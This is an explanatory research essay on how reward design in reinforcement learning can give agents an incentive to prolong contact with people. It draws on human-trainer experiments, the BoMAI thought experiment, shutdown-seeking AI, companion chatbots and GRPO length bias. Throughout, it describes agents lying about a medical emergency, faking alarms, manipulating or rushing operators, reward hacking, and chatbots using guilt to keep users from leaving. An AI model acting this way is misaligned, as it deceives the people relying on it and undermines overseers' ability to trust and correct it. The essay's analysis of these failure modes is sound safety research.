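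They also show why an agent benefits from knowing how much time is left. In a small example, the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after the jump it loses 1 at every step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that can't tell the time can't learn this plan, so the best it can do is never jump. BoMAI's choice in the emergency has the same structure, since it earns most by withholding the diagnosis until step 20. Hiding the clock wouldn't help the operator, because an agent that never knew when the last step had come would never give the diagnosis, and BoMAI could count the steps anyway.

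If a designer treats the operator's departure as a cut-off rather than a true ending, the agent receives an estimate of its future reward when the operator leaves. An accurate estimate would credit the 19 missing steps with 13.3, which is the balanced payment. But the robot in the experiment had no influence over the clock, while an operator leaves in response to what the agent tells them. The agent therefore has a reason to make its future reward look high at the moment of departure, perhaps by hinting at a breakthrough it was about to explain. Pardo and colleagues also note that their method needs reliable predictions, and here the prediction is about a conversation that didn't take place, with a patient who had good reason to leave.

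Extra rewards for progress can also end up rewarding the agent for the operator's departure. A well-known way to add these rewards without changing which policy is best is to score every situation and reward the agent at each step by the change in score. Suppose the score is the operator's mood, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 before they leave. Without discounting, the extra rewards add up to 0.4 and the agent keeps them, so it gains when the operator leaves in a better mood. *PlatoLTL* (2026) points out that when an episode ends early, the term left over from these rewards depends on the path the agent took and would bias the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard fix, which is to set the score to 0 at every ending. The agent then loses 0.9 as the operator leaves, and the extra rewards total −0.5 whatever the operator's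 final mood.

Ending an episode may also be a form of feedback that the credited reward doesn't reflect. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies people who give feedback by stopping the agent, and notes that their decisions to stop may not match the reward. BoMAI's operator may press the button because they are disgusted or because they have a finished proof, and the computer enters the same zeros either way.

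### Agents that seek the ending

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. People put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI has done useful work. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that a skilled hacker could open. If the AI becomes dangerously good at hacking, it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

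Goldstein and Robinson think the goal of shutting down is easier to put into a reward function than human flourishing. A trainer could reward the AI each time it presses a shutdown button, though it might then come to care about the button and disable the shutdown. They mention the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a way to build the goal in more deeply. They also expect an AI with this goal to stop once it has achieved it, because it can't do anything further after shutting down. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may keep gathering resources to be sure.

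Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a paper for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, adds a secondary goal of being helpful and places the AI inside two barriers. The inner one is deliberately weak and the outer one is as strong as possible, with the off switch between them. He gives an informal proof that people would then never create a dangerous AI, but it rests on four assumptions:

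- For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to get through the inner barrier.
- People try out an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI goes straight to the switch.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and he doubts the last one in particular. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off may strengthen the inner barrier until the AI stays on. He also worries that the AI might waste its time looking for a way out, or find one only after society has come to depend on the AI.

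The main objection to such agents, which Soares and colleagues made in 2015, is that an AI that wants to shut down will manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might behave in the most annoying or dangerous way it can find, but reply that this failure is relatively safe because people can switch the AI off, learn from what it did and try again. They also suggest a "slow shutdown" that takes away most of the AI's computing power but leaves it running, so that it would reach its goal more slowly by misbehaving than by doing the work.

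BoMAI with 1 subtracted from every reward tries to make the operator leave in much the same way, by raising a false alarm. The operator could copy the slow shutdown by refusing to leave when provoked and entering the lowest grade for all 20 steps. The agent's total reward would then be -20, compared with -6 in an ordinary session. This works against insults, which the operator can recognise, but not against a claim that the operator is having a stroke. The operator can't tell whether such a claim is false, and staying to punish the agent for a true one could kill them.

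Conitzer would counter manipulation by giving the AI an easier way out. An AI that could talk people into doing dangerous things could surely talk someone into visiting a website, so he suggests letting it through the inner barrier when someone visits a particular website. In BoMAI's room, the operator's button is the only way out. The designer could give the agent its own button, and it would no longer need to frighten anyone. But with no reward above 0, the agent could press that button before answering a single question, and good work could not earn it more. The designer would have to withhold the button until someone judged that the agent had done something useful.

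## Evidence that systems rewarded by people prolong the contact

The case for a retention incentive has so far rested on worked examples with invented grades. But people have been training agents by hand since the early 2000s, and there are records of how they grade. These trainers grade more generously than a designer might expect, which causes many problems.

### Trainers praise more than they punish

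In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained agents by hand, 27 to play Tetris and 19 to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five of the trainers gave more positive reward than negative in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone also cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 people rewarded more often than they punished during the first quarter of training, when the agent is usually at its worst.

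These trainers' grades averaged above 0, even though their scales allowed negative grades. When missing steps count as 0, an average above 0 is enough to give the agent an incentive to keep the operator present.

Earlier designers had mostly avoided the consequences, apparently without noticing. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors from previous projects, emailing the researchers when a paper didn't report one. Most were between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone's own system, TAMER, used 0. Designers who write the reward function themselves rarely go below 0.9. One of the earlier projects used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of an immediate one.

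### Agents that won't finish

Suppose an agent stands one square short of its goal. The trainer gives 1 for each step toward the goal and −0.5 for each step away, and the episode ends when the agent arrives. Finishing now earns 1. The agent could also step back, step forward again and then finish, which earns

−0.5 + γ + γ²

This is more than 1 when γ is above about 0.82, and an agent that gains by stepping back once gains even more by never finishing. At γ = 0.99, walking back and forth forever is worth about 24.6. The agent therefore never reaches the goal, even though the trainer has praised every good step and punished every bad one.

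Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a route that starts and ends in the same state and gives the agent more reward than punishment along the way. If such a circuit exists, future reward is not discounted (γ = 1), and reaching the goal ends the episode, then an agent that maximises its return never reaches the goal, however large the reward for getting there.

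They tested this first with the 19 people who had trained the car. For each trainer, they took a model that predicted the reward that person would give for any action in any situation, then trained new agents on its predictions, using 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts at the hill, and each attempt stopped after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top.

At γ = 1, agents trained on each of the 19 reward models ended training with the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the models. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same route until time ran out. Many had driven well at first and then got worse as they learned more about the reward. With all 19 models, agents also received more reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were getting better at collecting reward even as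 their driving got worse.

These trainers had graded an agent that cared only about the next reward. They might have graded a far-sighted agent differently, so in a second experiment people trained the far-sighted agents directly.

The agent was a cartoon robot that had to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps, and the robot moved about once every 0.8 seconds. Trainers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, pressed one key for reward (1) and another for punishment (−1). Pressing faster made the signal stronger. Knox and Stone assigned each trainer at random to one of five discount factors. After they excluded unusable records, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 in each group. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

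Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. The published significance tests are consistent with these counts of robots that reached the water all five times: 10 of 10 at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, but a difference as large as the one between γ = 0 and γ = 1 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

If the robot had taken the shortest route to the water every time, its trainer would have finished after 95 steps, or 76 seconds. A trainer whose robot never reached the water had to stay for all 300 steps, which took four minutes. The robot predicted reward from its position and next move and had no representation of a person who could leave, so it wasn't trying to keep the trainer there. These experiments therefore show agents prolonging a task, with longer contact with the trainer as a side effect.

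The maze still resembles the emergency example, because success ends the supply of reward.

### Can trainers grade their way out of it?

A trainer who understood the problem could punish each step back at least as hard as they rewarded each step forward. Some trainers seem to have discovered something like this. At γ = 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained, "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

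We should interpret the shift cautiously, because a robot that wanders makes more bad moves. A trainer could apply the same rule in every group and still punish a wandering robot more often.

Most trainers didn't solve the problem in any case. When Knox and Stone examined the 42 reward models, they found at least one positive circuit in 35 of them, or 83.3%. Half of the trainers who had mostly punished had still created one. (The 2013 follow-up paper gives 66.7% for this, which is the figure that the original paper gives for trainers who mostly rewarded.)

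A crude fix is to punish everything the agent does. The agent then heads for the goal as fast as it can, because only reaching the goal stops the punishment. Like subtracting 1 from every grade, this works only if every way of ending the episode is good.

Strong discounting is safer because the future reward from circling counts for too little to outweigh the reward for the next good step. With γ = 0, the robot in the maze made whichever move it expected the trainer to like most. But the trainer then has to teach every move separately, because the agent can't use the information that there is water at the end.

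### Making the goal lead back to the start

In 2013, Knox and Stone tried a different remedy in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, changing what happened at the goal but not the trainers or the keys. When the robot reached the water, it reappeared at the start and carried on, and all later reward still counted toward its return. A task like this, with no final state, is called a continuing task.

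If the agent in the earlier example reappears two squares from the goal each time it arrives, going to the goal over and over earns 1 at every step, while stepping back and forth earns an average of 0.25. Finishing is then the best way to get more reward, so the agent no longer has to choose between completing the task and being praised.

The results changed a lot. The 107 trainers were spread over the same five discount factors. At γ = 0.99, 19 of the 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 steps, as did 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9. Even at γ = 1, which is usually a poor choice for a task that never ends, 12 of 23 did. The discount factor made no significant difference among the groups with γ below 1. In the groups at 0.9 and below, robots that did better now also received a more positive mix of reward, as a trainer would expect.

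The comparison between the two mazes has a flaw because Knox and Stone ran the experiments at different times with different people. One of the six experiments in their longer journal article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), gives a cleaner comparison. They added a black pit closer to the start than the water and randomly assigned trainers to an episodic or a continuing version, both with γ = 0.99. Robots with the same planning method were far more likely to reach the water ten times in the continuing version (p < 0.0001, with 15 and 16 trainers in the two groups).

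Punishing everything the robot does also fails when the maze has a pit. In the episodic version, the robot ends the punishment sooner by falling in than by finding the water, so its best plan is to keep falling in. An agent could similarly escape punishment by frightening its operator out of the room.

In the continuing version, the departure payoff is the reward the agent can expect from the next episode. Knox and Stone point this out and compare it to an animal that finishes one activity and is free to earn rewards from another. A doctor with a full waiting room has less reason to detain a patient than one whose income stops when the patient leaves. The equivalent for an agent with an operator would be a new operator who sits down as soon as the last one leaves. BoMAI can't use this remedy as it stands, because its designers want it to ignore reward from later episodes.

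Looking further ahead also helped robots find the water from new positions and by new routes. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the route and placed them in each of ten squares off it. Of the 19 successful robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. When they blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one robot each at 0.9 and 1 and none at lower values. So a designer who relies on strong discounting loses an agent that can work out what the trainer wanted. Knox and Stone note that the far-sighted robots may also have explored more of the maze during training, which would explain part of the difference.

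### Lingering without an incentive to linger

The continuing version worked well for a robot that could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. Most real tasks have far too many situations for this, so an agent focuses its computation on those it can reach soon.

Knox and Stone built a second robot that planned by simulating routes of 40 steps from its current position. In the continuing maze, it needed a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the first robot. The best policy still led to the water, but this robot often failed to find it.

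The suspected cause is again that trainers are generous with praise. The robot initially valued every square at 0. Praise near the start raised the values of the squares there, while unvisited squares stayed at 0. The robot therefore kept returning to familiar squares, where more praise raised their values further. It could only learn that the squares near the water were better by going there.

Knox and Stone also found that the second robot, the worse planner, did better in the episodic maze with the pit, where circling could be the best way to collect reward. It reached the water ten times significantly more often than the first robot. They think this was because it was less likely to find the positive circuits. A designer who saw only its success might conclude that the reward scheme was safe, then find that the scheme failed with a more capable agent.

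Retention incentives are hard to identify in real systems because an agent can linger either because doing so earns more reward or because it has never learned what else it could do, and a log of its behaviour may look the same in both cases. Giving the agent a better planner would help to distinguish them, since it should eliminate lingering caused by ignorance of the alternatives and increase lingering caused by reward.

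### Reward as a message

Trainers may be grading sensibly while the agent misunderstands them, although the discussion so far has treated the trainers as repeatedly making the same mistake. A dog owner who says "good dog" halfway down the path may mean that the dog took the right step, not that it should try to earn praise as often as possible.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people intend a reward as a comment on an action or as a quantity for the learner to add up. Their participants trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The difference matters when a dog can repeat a loop of actions that earns more reward than punishment. Such a loop does no harm if the dog treats each reward as a comment on an action, but a dog that adds up its rewards has a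 reason to keep repeating the loop instead of entering the house.

In the first experiment, 39 people were shown 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. They responded to each move on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The responses of 36 of them created at least one positive circuit, meaning a loop of moves that would give the dog a net reward. The researchers had also asked participants what a dog would think of various mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by two praises, so they could check that a circuit was positive by the participant's own account. On one six-step loop through the garden and back to the start, a dog would have had an average net gain of 1.2, where the treats at the top of the scale are worth 1.

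The labels might have confused people because the scale mixed physical rewards and punishments with praise and scolding. When Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with only physical rewards and punishments on the scale, 36 of 40 people produced positive circuits, and 35 of 40 did with only praise and scolding.

A later experiment tested whether people correct the problem once they see a dog exploiting them. In it, 180 participants trained a dog over ten simulated days and could earn a bonus if it then did well on its own. Some dogs treated the feedback as evidence about which actions were correct, while others worked out how to collect the most reward. Participants could teach the whole task to the first kind. The second kind learned to stay on the path but walked up and down it collecting praise, and didn't reliably enter the house.

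The participants didn't cut the praise for intermediate steps when a dog exploited it. They even gave slightly more to the dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. The task was possible, because simulated teachers that rewarded arrival highly and punished steps backward could train every kind of dog within the same limits. The result was much the same when a second group of 180 participants trained dogs that never made random moves, which should have made the exploitation easier to see.

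This is good evidence about what people mean when they grade, at least for short tasks with cartoon dogs. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do, because the designer decides how the agent uses the grades.

### What this means for keeping the operator

In the emergency question, the operator gives the true answer a 1 and would have given the false one 0.7. An agent that treats grades as evidence learns that the true answer is better. It doesn't compare 1 with 14, because nineteen more grades for other answers have no bearing on whether this one was right. This removes the incentive to retain the operator without changing any of the operator's grades.

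The agent could still have other reasons to keep the operator present. If it planned ahead to find out what the operator wants, it might value another hour of grading for the information. The learners that Ho and colleagues built don't plan this way; they choose the action most likely to be correct given the feedback so far. An agent that treats grades as evidence also depends on the operator's judgement, so flattery could mislead it.

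MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that the feedback people give an agent depends on how it has been behaving. They showed participants a virtual dog that had behaved badly, acceptably or well in two earlier rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route, and participants graded each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step received an average grade of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

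People were therefore grading the step against what they had come to expect from the dog. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage, which is the expected return from an action minus the expected return from the agent's usual behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around it called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) and used it to train five behaviours on a physical robot. A positive grade makes the action more likely, a negative grade makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged.

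If operators graded this way, the retention incentive would shrink by itself. A reliable agent would get grades near 0 for its usual good work, so it would lose almost no reward if the operator left. Ho and colleagues found that praise fell only partway. In one of their experiments, a dog did the task perfectly for seven days in a row, and participants gradually praised it less, but the correct steps along the path still earned about 0.4 after that. An agent that adds up these grades would still lose reward if the operator left.

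COACH also doesn't remove the problem in every form. People react slowly, and they often want to praise a whole sequence of actions, so the version for live training lets a grade affect earlier actions as well. The influence fades by a factor λ (lambda) with each step. If f₀ is the feedback on an action and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback on later steps, the action's total push is proportional to

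f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …

This has the same form as a discounted return, with λ in place of γ. If operators keep giving 0.7 for ordinary answers, the false answer in the emergency example is reinforced more strongly than the true one once λ passes about 0.3, just as it became the better choice for a planner once γ passed that value. If grades for ordinary answers fall to 0, the later terms vanish and the true answer is reinforced more strongly. Whether COACH encourages an agent to keep people around therefore depends on how far it spreads the feedback and how quickly people stop praising what they have come to expect. The trainer has some control over how far feedback spreads, because the live version lets them choose between slow and fast fading.

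### Chat systems that hold on to their users

None of these agents could talk or persuade a trainer to stay. Chatbots can do both, and people can close a chat at any moment. But the evidence from chatbots is harder to interpret, because a chatbot might prolong a conversation for at least three reasons.

A chatbot might prolong a conversation because its reward adds up over turns, so that longer conversations earn more even though nobody chose to reward length. Alternatively, a company might have deliberately chosen length or return visits as the training target. The chatbot might also be imitating the reluctant goodbyes between people in its training data, such as novels and chat logs, which it can do without ever having been rewarded for it.

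Knox and Stone's maze experiments isolate the first cause. The experimenters wanted the robot to finish quickly and told the trainers so, and the robot had no human conversation to copy. Changing only whether reaching the goal ended the reward changed how often the robot reached it.

A clear example of the second cause comes from Chai Research, which runs a chatbot platform. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues trained a model to score possible replies, using signals from users' behaviour instead of grades. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the system rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made the average conversation up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

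The underlying language model, GPT-J, was small even then, so the study is mainly of historical interest as a measure of what chatbots can do. But it shows that choosing among a model's replies is enough to prolong contact. The model needs no long-term plan, because the scoring system applies the company's target to each choice.

We can't tell from the figures how much of the gain came from better conversation. People stay longer with a chatbot that is funny or remembers what they said, but also with one that keeps promising to reveal a secret.

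Farewells are more informative because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. About two in five of the apps' replies used one of six tactics to keep the user from leaving, including appeals to guilt and hints that the user was about to miss something.

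They then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The tactics increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, while enjoyment did not. A system that counts messages would score even an argument with the chatbot as a success. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, which a company would miss if it measured only the current session.

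The experiments show that a reply to a goodbye can prolong contact by itself, since participants saw different replies in otherwise controlled chats. The audit of the apps shows that such replies are common, but an outsider can't tell from the replies alone where they come from. The companies may have trained for longer sessions, written clingy characters because users like them, or left in place a pattern the model learned from human writing.

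An experimenter could separate the causes by starting with several copies of one language model, all trained on the same human writing. One copy would get no further training, which would show how much of the effort to prolong conversations comes from imitation. A second would get a grade after every reply, added up over the conversation, and a third would get one grade for the whole conversation. A fourth would get a reward for session length, to represent a company's deliberate choice. People would then say goodbye to each copy, and the experimenter would compare the replies. If the copy graded on every reply tried harder to prolong the conversation than the copy graded once, adding up the grades would be the likely cause, because the graders would have asked both for the same thing.

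## A single reward at the end: what it removes and what it leaves

In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai suggested giving BoMAI a single total reward instead of one after each answer. BoMAI can work with this because it picks a policy at the start of an episode that covers everything that might happen until the end, so it doesn't need a reward after each answer to decide what to do next. Dai expected the change to remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room, but he called it only a partial fix for the emergency question.

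Cohen replied that BoMAI would act the same way if it worked out each action as it went along, because a plan made at the start already covers every position the agent might reach. So the proposal only requires an agent that maximizes reward over the whole episode. A learner that maximizes only the next reward, like Knox and Stone's TAMER, would have no reward to pursue until the last step.

### Three ways to enter one number

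Dai offered two versions. The operator could enter a single total at any time, or enter any number of ratings, with only the last one counting. Cohen's reply added a third, in which the operator gives one reward, which ends the episode.

In every version the agent compares two ratings. Let x be the rating it expects if the operator rates it now and leaves, and let y be the rating it expects if the operator stays longer. The retention incentive is

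y − x

so the agent gains by keeping the operator whenever it expects a better rating later than it would get now. With reward at every step, the incentive was (m − k) × r̄, which grows with the number of steps that remain. A rating between 0 and 1 can't improve by more than 1, so the incentive now has the same ceiling in an episode of 20 steps as in one of 20,000.

An agent that maximises its return will pursue even a gain of 0.01, so a low ceiling doesn't make the incentive harmless. The ceiling matters because it puts anything the agent could gain by stalling on the same scale as the operator's rating of the answer. When reward came at every step, the operator's higher grade for the truth was tiny beside the reward from stalling. The agent now earns more by telling the truth if the operator's single rating is higher for the truth than for the lie.

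This depends on the operator using a fixed scale. Dai used the word "total", and an operator might take it literally and add up what they would have given at each step. Twenty useful answers would then earn 14 and a single life-saving one would earn 1, as before. Even on a scale from 0 to 1, an operator who feels that longer sessions deserve more gives the agent a reason to prolong them.

The versions differ in what happens after the operator enters a number. If a single total is final but the session goes on, nothing the agent does afterwards can change its return. If the operator enters the total at step 5 and asks the agent about their symptoms at step 6, the agent gets the same return whether it tells the truth or lies, and Cohen and colleagues specify that BoMAI breaks ties between equally good policies arbitrarily. Their version avoids this because the session ends when the operator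 enters the reward.

If only the last entry counts, the agent has something to lose until the end, because an operator who finds a mistake at step 15 can replace a 0.9 with a 0.2. But the agent may also gain from being able to choose when to stop. Suppose the current entry is 0.7, and each further answer leads the operator to replace it with either 0.9 or 0.4, with equal chances. One more answer is worth 0.65 on average, so the agent would rather the operator left now. With two answers left, it can try to end the session if the first brings a 0.9 and carry on if it brings a 0.4. That plan is worth

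(0.9 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.775

so now the agent prefers the operator to stay. With more answers left, the value climbs toward 0.9 but never passes it. All this assumes that the agent can get the operator to leave on cue. If it can, a longer session still strengthens the retention incentive, though by far less than it did with reward at every step.

### The emergency question again

Suppose the operator describes the same symptoms at the first of 20 steps. If the agent truthfully answers yes, they enter a reward of 1 and leave immediately. If it lies and answers no, they stay to the end and rate the session 0.7. The truthful answer now earns 0.3 more than the lie, whereas the lie earned 13 more when the operator gave a reward at every step. Handing over a proof in twenty instalments also earns no more than giving it all at once, unless the operator rates the slow version higher.

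With a single rating, the theorem that BoMAI eventually matches its human mentor's reward also becomes more useful. An honest mentor still gets a reward of 1, so an agent that gets 0.7 by lying no longer matches the mentor.

But the agent has no reason to hurry. If the operator would still enter a 1 for a correct diagnosis at step 20, the agent gets the same reward whether it gives the diagnosis at step 1 or step 20, and BoMAI might do either. The operator could lower the reward for a delayed answer. A designer could also discount later reward, though BoMAI doesn't do this within an episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per step, making the operator wait five steps increases the agent's return only if the rating rises from 0.7 to more than 0.90.

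So far, the frightened operator has stopped to type a rating on the way out. Let u be the probability that they rush out after a yes without entering anything, and let d be the default that the computer enters for them. The true answer is then worth

(1 − u) × 1 + u × d

against 0.7 for the lie. With a default of 0, the lie wins once u passes 0.3. With a default of 0.5, it wins once u passes 0.6. With a default of 0.7, the truth does at least as well as the lie however likely the operator is to run. But that default gives an agent that expects a rating of 0.3 a reason to drive the operator out before they can enter it, for a gain of 0.4. Choosing the default raises the same problem as choosing the departure payoff, except that a mistake now costs at most 1.

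In the last-entry version, an operator's latest entry stands if they leave, but there is no default if they run out of the room after the first answer without entering anything. In Cohen's version, the designers could prevent anyone from leaving without giving a rating by making the door open only once the reward is entered. But a person in an emergency might type any number, and it is unkind to make them type one at all. The computer would still need a default in case the operator collapsed and time ran out.

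The operator in these cases also believes the true answer. Suppose instead that they find a true yes alarmist and rate it 0.5, but rate a reassuring, false no 0.8. The lie then earns 0.3 more whether they enter the rating at step 1 or step 20, because nothing they learn inside the room changes their mind. They might rate the answers differently after visiting the hospital, but BoMAI's rules require the operator to enter every reward before the door opens.

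| How the operator gives reward | True answer | False answer | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step, for 20 steps | 1 | 14 | the false answer |
| Once, before leaving | 1 | 0.7 | the true answer |
| Once, but they run out unrated and the default is 0 | 0 | 0.7 | the false answer |
| Once, but they doubt the truth and like the lie | 0.5 | 0.8 | the false answer |

Dai called his fix partial without explaining why, but the last two rows of the table justify that description. A designer can deal with the missing rating by choosing a better default. The doubtful operator is harder to deal with because the reward now measures exactly what the operator thinks, which in this case is mistaken.

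### Who picks the moment

An agent rewarded at every step always knows when the next rating will come, but if it gets a single total or a reward that ends the episode, somebody has to decide when to give that reward, and the agent can influence the decision.

An agent that expects a bad rating gains by putting it off. Suppose the operator has noticed a gap in the agent's proof and would rate it 0.3 now, but the agent could repair the gap in ten steps and earn 0.8. It gains 0.5 by asking for more time, and the operator would probably want it to ask. But it gains just as much if it spends the ten steps talking the operator out of the objection. Another commenter in the thread expected a sufficiently powerful agent to manipulate the operator whenever it expected a reward below 1.

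A single reward at the end gives the agent a reason to hurry when the operator is ready to give a good rating. Suppose the operator is impressed by a proof and would rate it 0.9, but would find its flaw after three more steps. The agent gains by getting the rating before then, perhaps by announcing that the work is complete or remarking that the operator must be tired. If only the last rating entered counts, the agent also has to get the operator to leave the room before they can revise it. The single reward creates this incentive, since BoMAI never gained from an early departure when it received a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. An operator who feels hurried at the end of a session has some reason to recheck the proof.

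The designers could instead have the computer prompt for the rating only at step 20. The agent could then no longer postpone the rating or bring it forward. If the operator's rating depends mostly on what they heard last, the agent could still save its best answer for step 19. An operator who has to go home at step 12 would leave without rating anything, so the designers would again have to choose a default.

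### What an agent can learn from one number

Dai's argument was about planning, and BoMAI can plan well with one reward per episode. But it also has to learn what earns that reward, and it learns less from one reward than from twenty.

If the operator rates a session of 20 answers at 0.6, the agent can't tell from that rating whether all 20 were mediocre or most were good and a few were terrible. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

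A made-up example shows how a single rating at the end can slow learning. Suppose the rating is the average quality of the 20 answers, and the quality of each varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. Improving one answer by 0.2 raises the rating by only 0.01, while chance variation in the other 19 moves it by about 0.2 × √19 ÷ 20 = 0.044. The agent would need to average the ratings from about 19 sessions with the improved answer to reduce this noise to the size of the improvement. If the operator rated that answer separately, its rating would rise by the full 0.2.

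BoMAI can learn from a single reward more easily than most agents because the operator also types a reply at every step. An operator who writes "this line is wrong" tells the agent which answer was at fault without adding to its return. The theorem about matching the mentor also still holds, because it compares only the total reward per episode. But the theorem covers only the long run and doesn't specify how many episodes BoMAI needs to catch up. A designer who moves from twenty ratings to one should expect catching up to take longer.

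### One score for a finished response

Most practical experience with end rewards comes from language models. A model writes its response one token at a time, and each token counts as an action. The response ends when the model produces a token that means "stop" or reaches its length limit. The whole response then gets one score from a person, a second model trained on people's preferences, or a program that checks the answer.

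Whether a model gets a single end reward depends on how the designers define an episode. If a person rates every reply in a chat and the training method treats each reply as its own episode, the model gets a single end reward for each reply. If the method also credits each reply with the ratings of later replies, the model gets per-step reward over the conversation and a reason to prolong it.

Within one response, the model controls how long the episode lasts, but extra tokens add nothing to the score by themselves. A planner with this reward would consider length only for its effect on the score. Trained models behave differently, and their responses often grow or shrink during training. Response length therefore tests whether a single reward at the end leaves episode length unaffected, although a long response doesn't necessarily mean a long visit, since a reader can stop halfway through.

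One cause of drift is that the score favours longer answers. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) cites earlier work on separating real quality from a superficial preference for length (Shen and colleagues, 2023) and on correcting evaluations for length (Dubois and colleagues, 2024). If a longer answer gets a better rating, the model has the same incentive as an agent that expects y to be above x.

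Checklists can make responses longer even when the grader doesn't prefer long answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined models trained on scores from rubrics, which list things a response should contain or avoid. During training, responses became much longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Longer responses did better on items that reward the presence of something, but not on items that reward its absence. The same pattern appeared on human-written rubrics that weren't used in training. A model that mentions more things will satisfy more of the list, and the rubrics didn't penalise enough of the errors that came with the added material.

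### Drift that comes from the training method

Response length can also drift when the score doesn't favour longer or shorter responses. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to solve problems, using a program to check its answers. Its responses grew steadily longer, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth could come from a division in the training formula.

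In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to each question, and a checker scores each one, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and it applies equally to every token in the response. This is a coarse solution to the credit assignment problem, because a good step in a failed proof gets the same advantage as the mistake that ruined it.

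GRPO then divides by the response's length, which dilutes both reward and penalty in a long response, as averaging over tokens does in PPO. If two responses in a group of four are right and two are wrong, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

| Response | Advantage | Length in tokens | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | +1 | 200 | +0.005 |
| Right and long | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
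| Wrong and short | −1 | 200 | −0.005 |
| Wrong and long | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

Suppose that early in its response, the model can either give up quickly or ramble on, and will be wrong either way. Training discourages giving up five times as strongly as rambling, so the model learns to ramble when it doesn't know the answer. A planner would have no preference between the two, since both score 0.

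Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every chunk of text has the same length and dividing by that length is harmless.

Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics questions with each method. Under both, responses got longer as scores rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after scores levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test questions substantially shorter. So part of the growth accompanied better scores and part came from the division. The checker looked only at whether the final answer was correct, so longer responses couldn't have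 raised the reward by impressing a judge.

### Later corrections

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that a model trained with GRPO's averaging tended to write longer responses when it was wrong than when it was right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because hard questions require more work and also produce more mistakes. Comparing training methods on the same questions, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

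The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that omit the division by length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that Dr. GRPO, by dropping this division, reduces the bias but makes the updates noisier. It also attributes the bias to choices about averaging rather than to the checkable rewards themselves.

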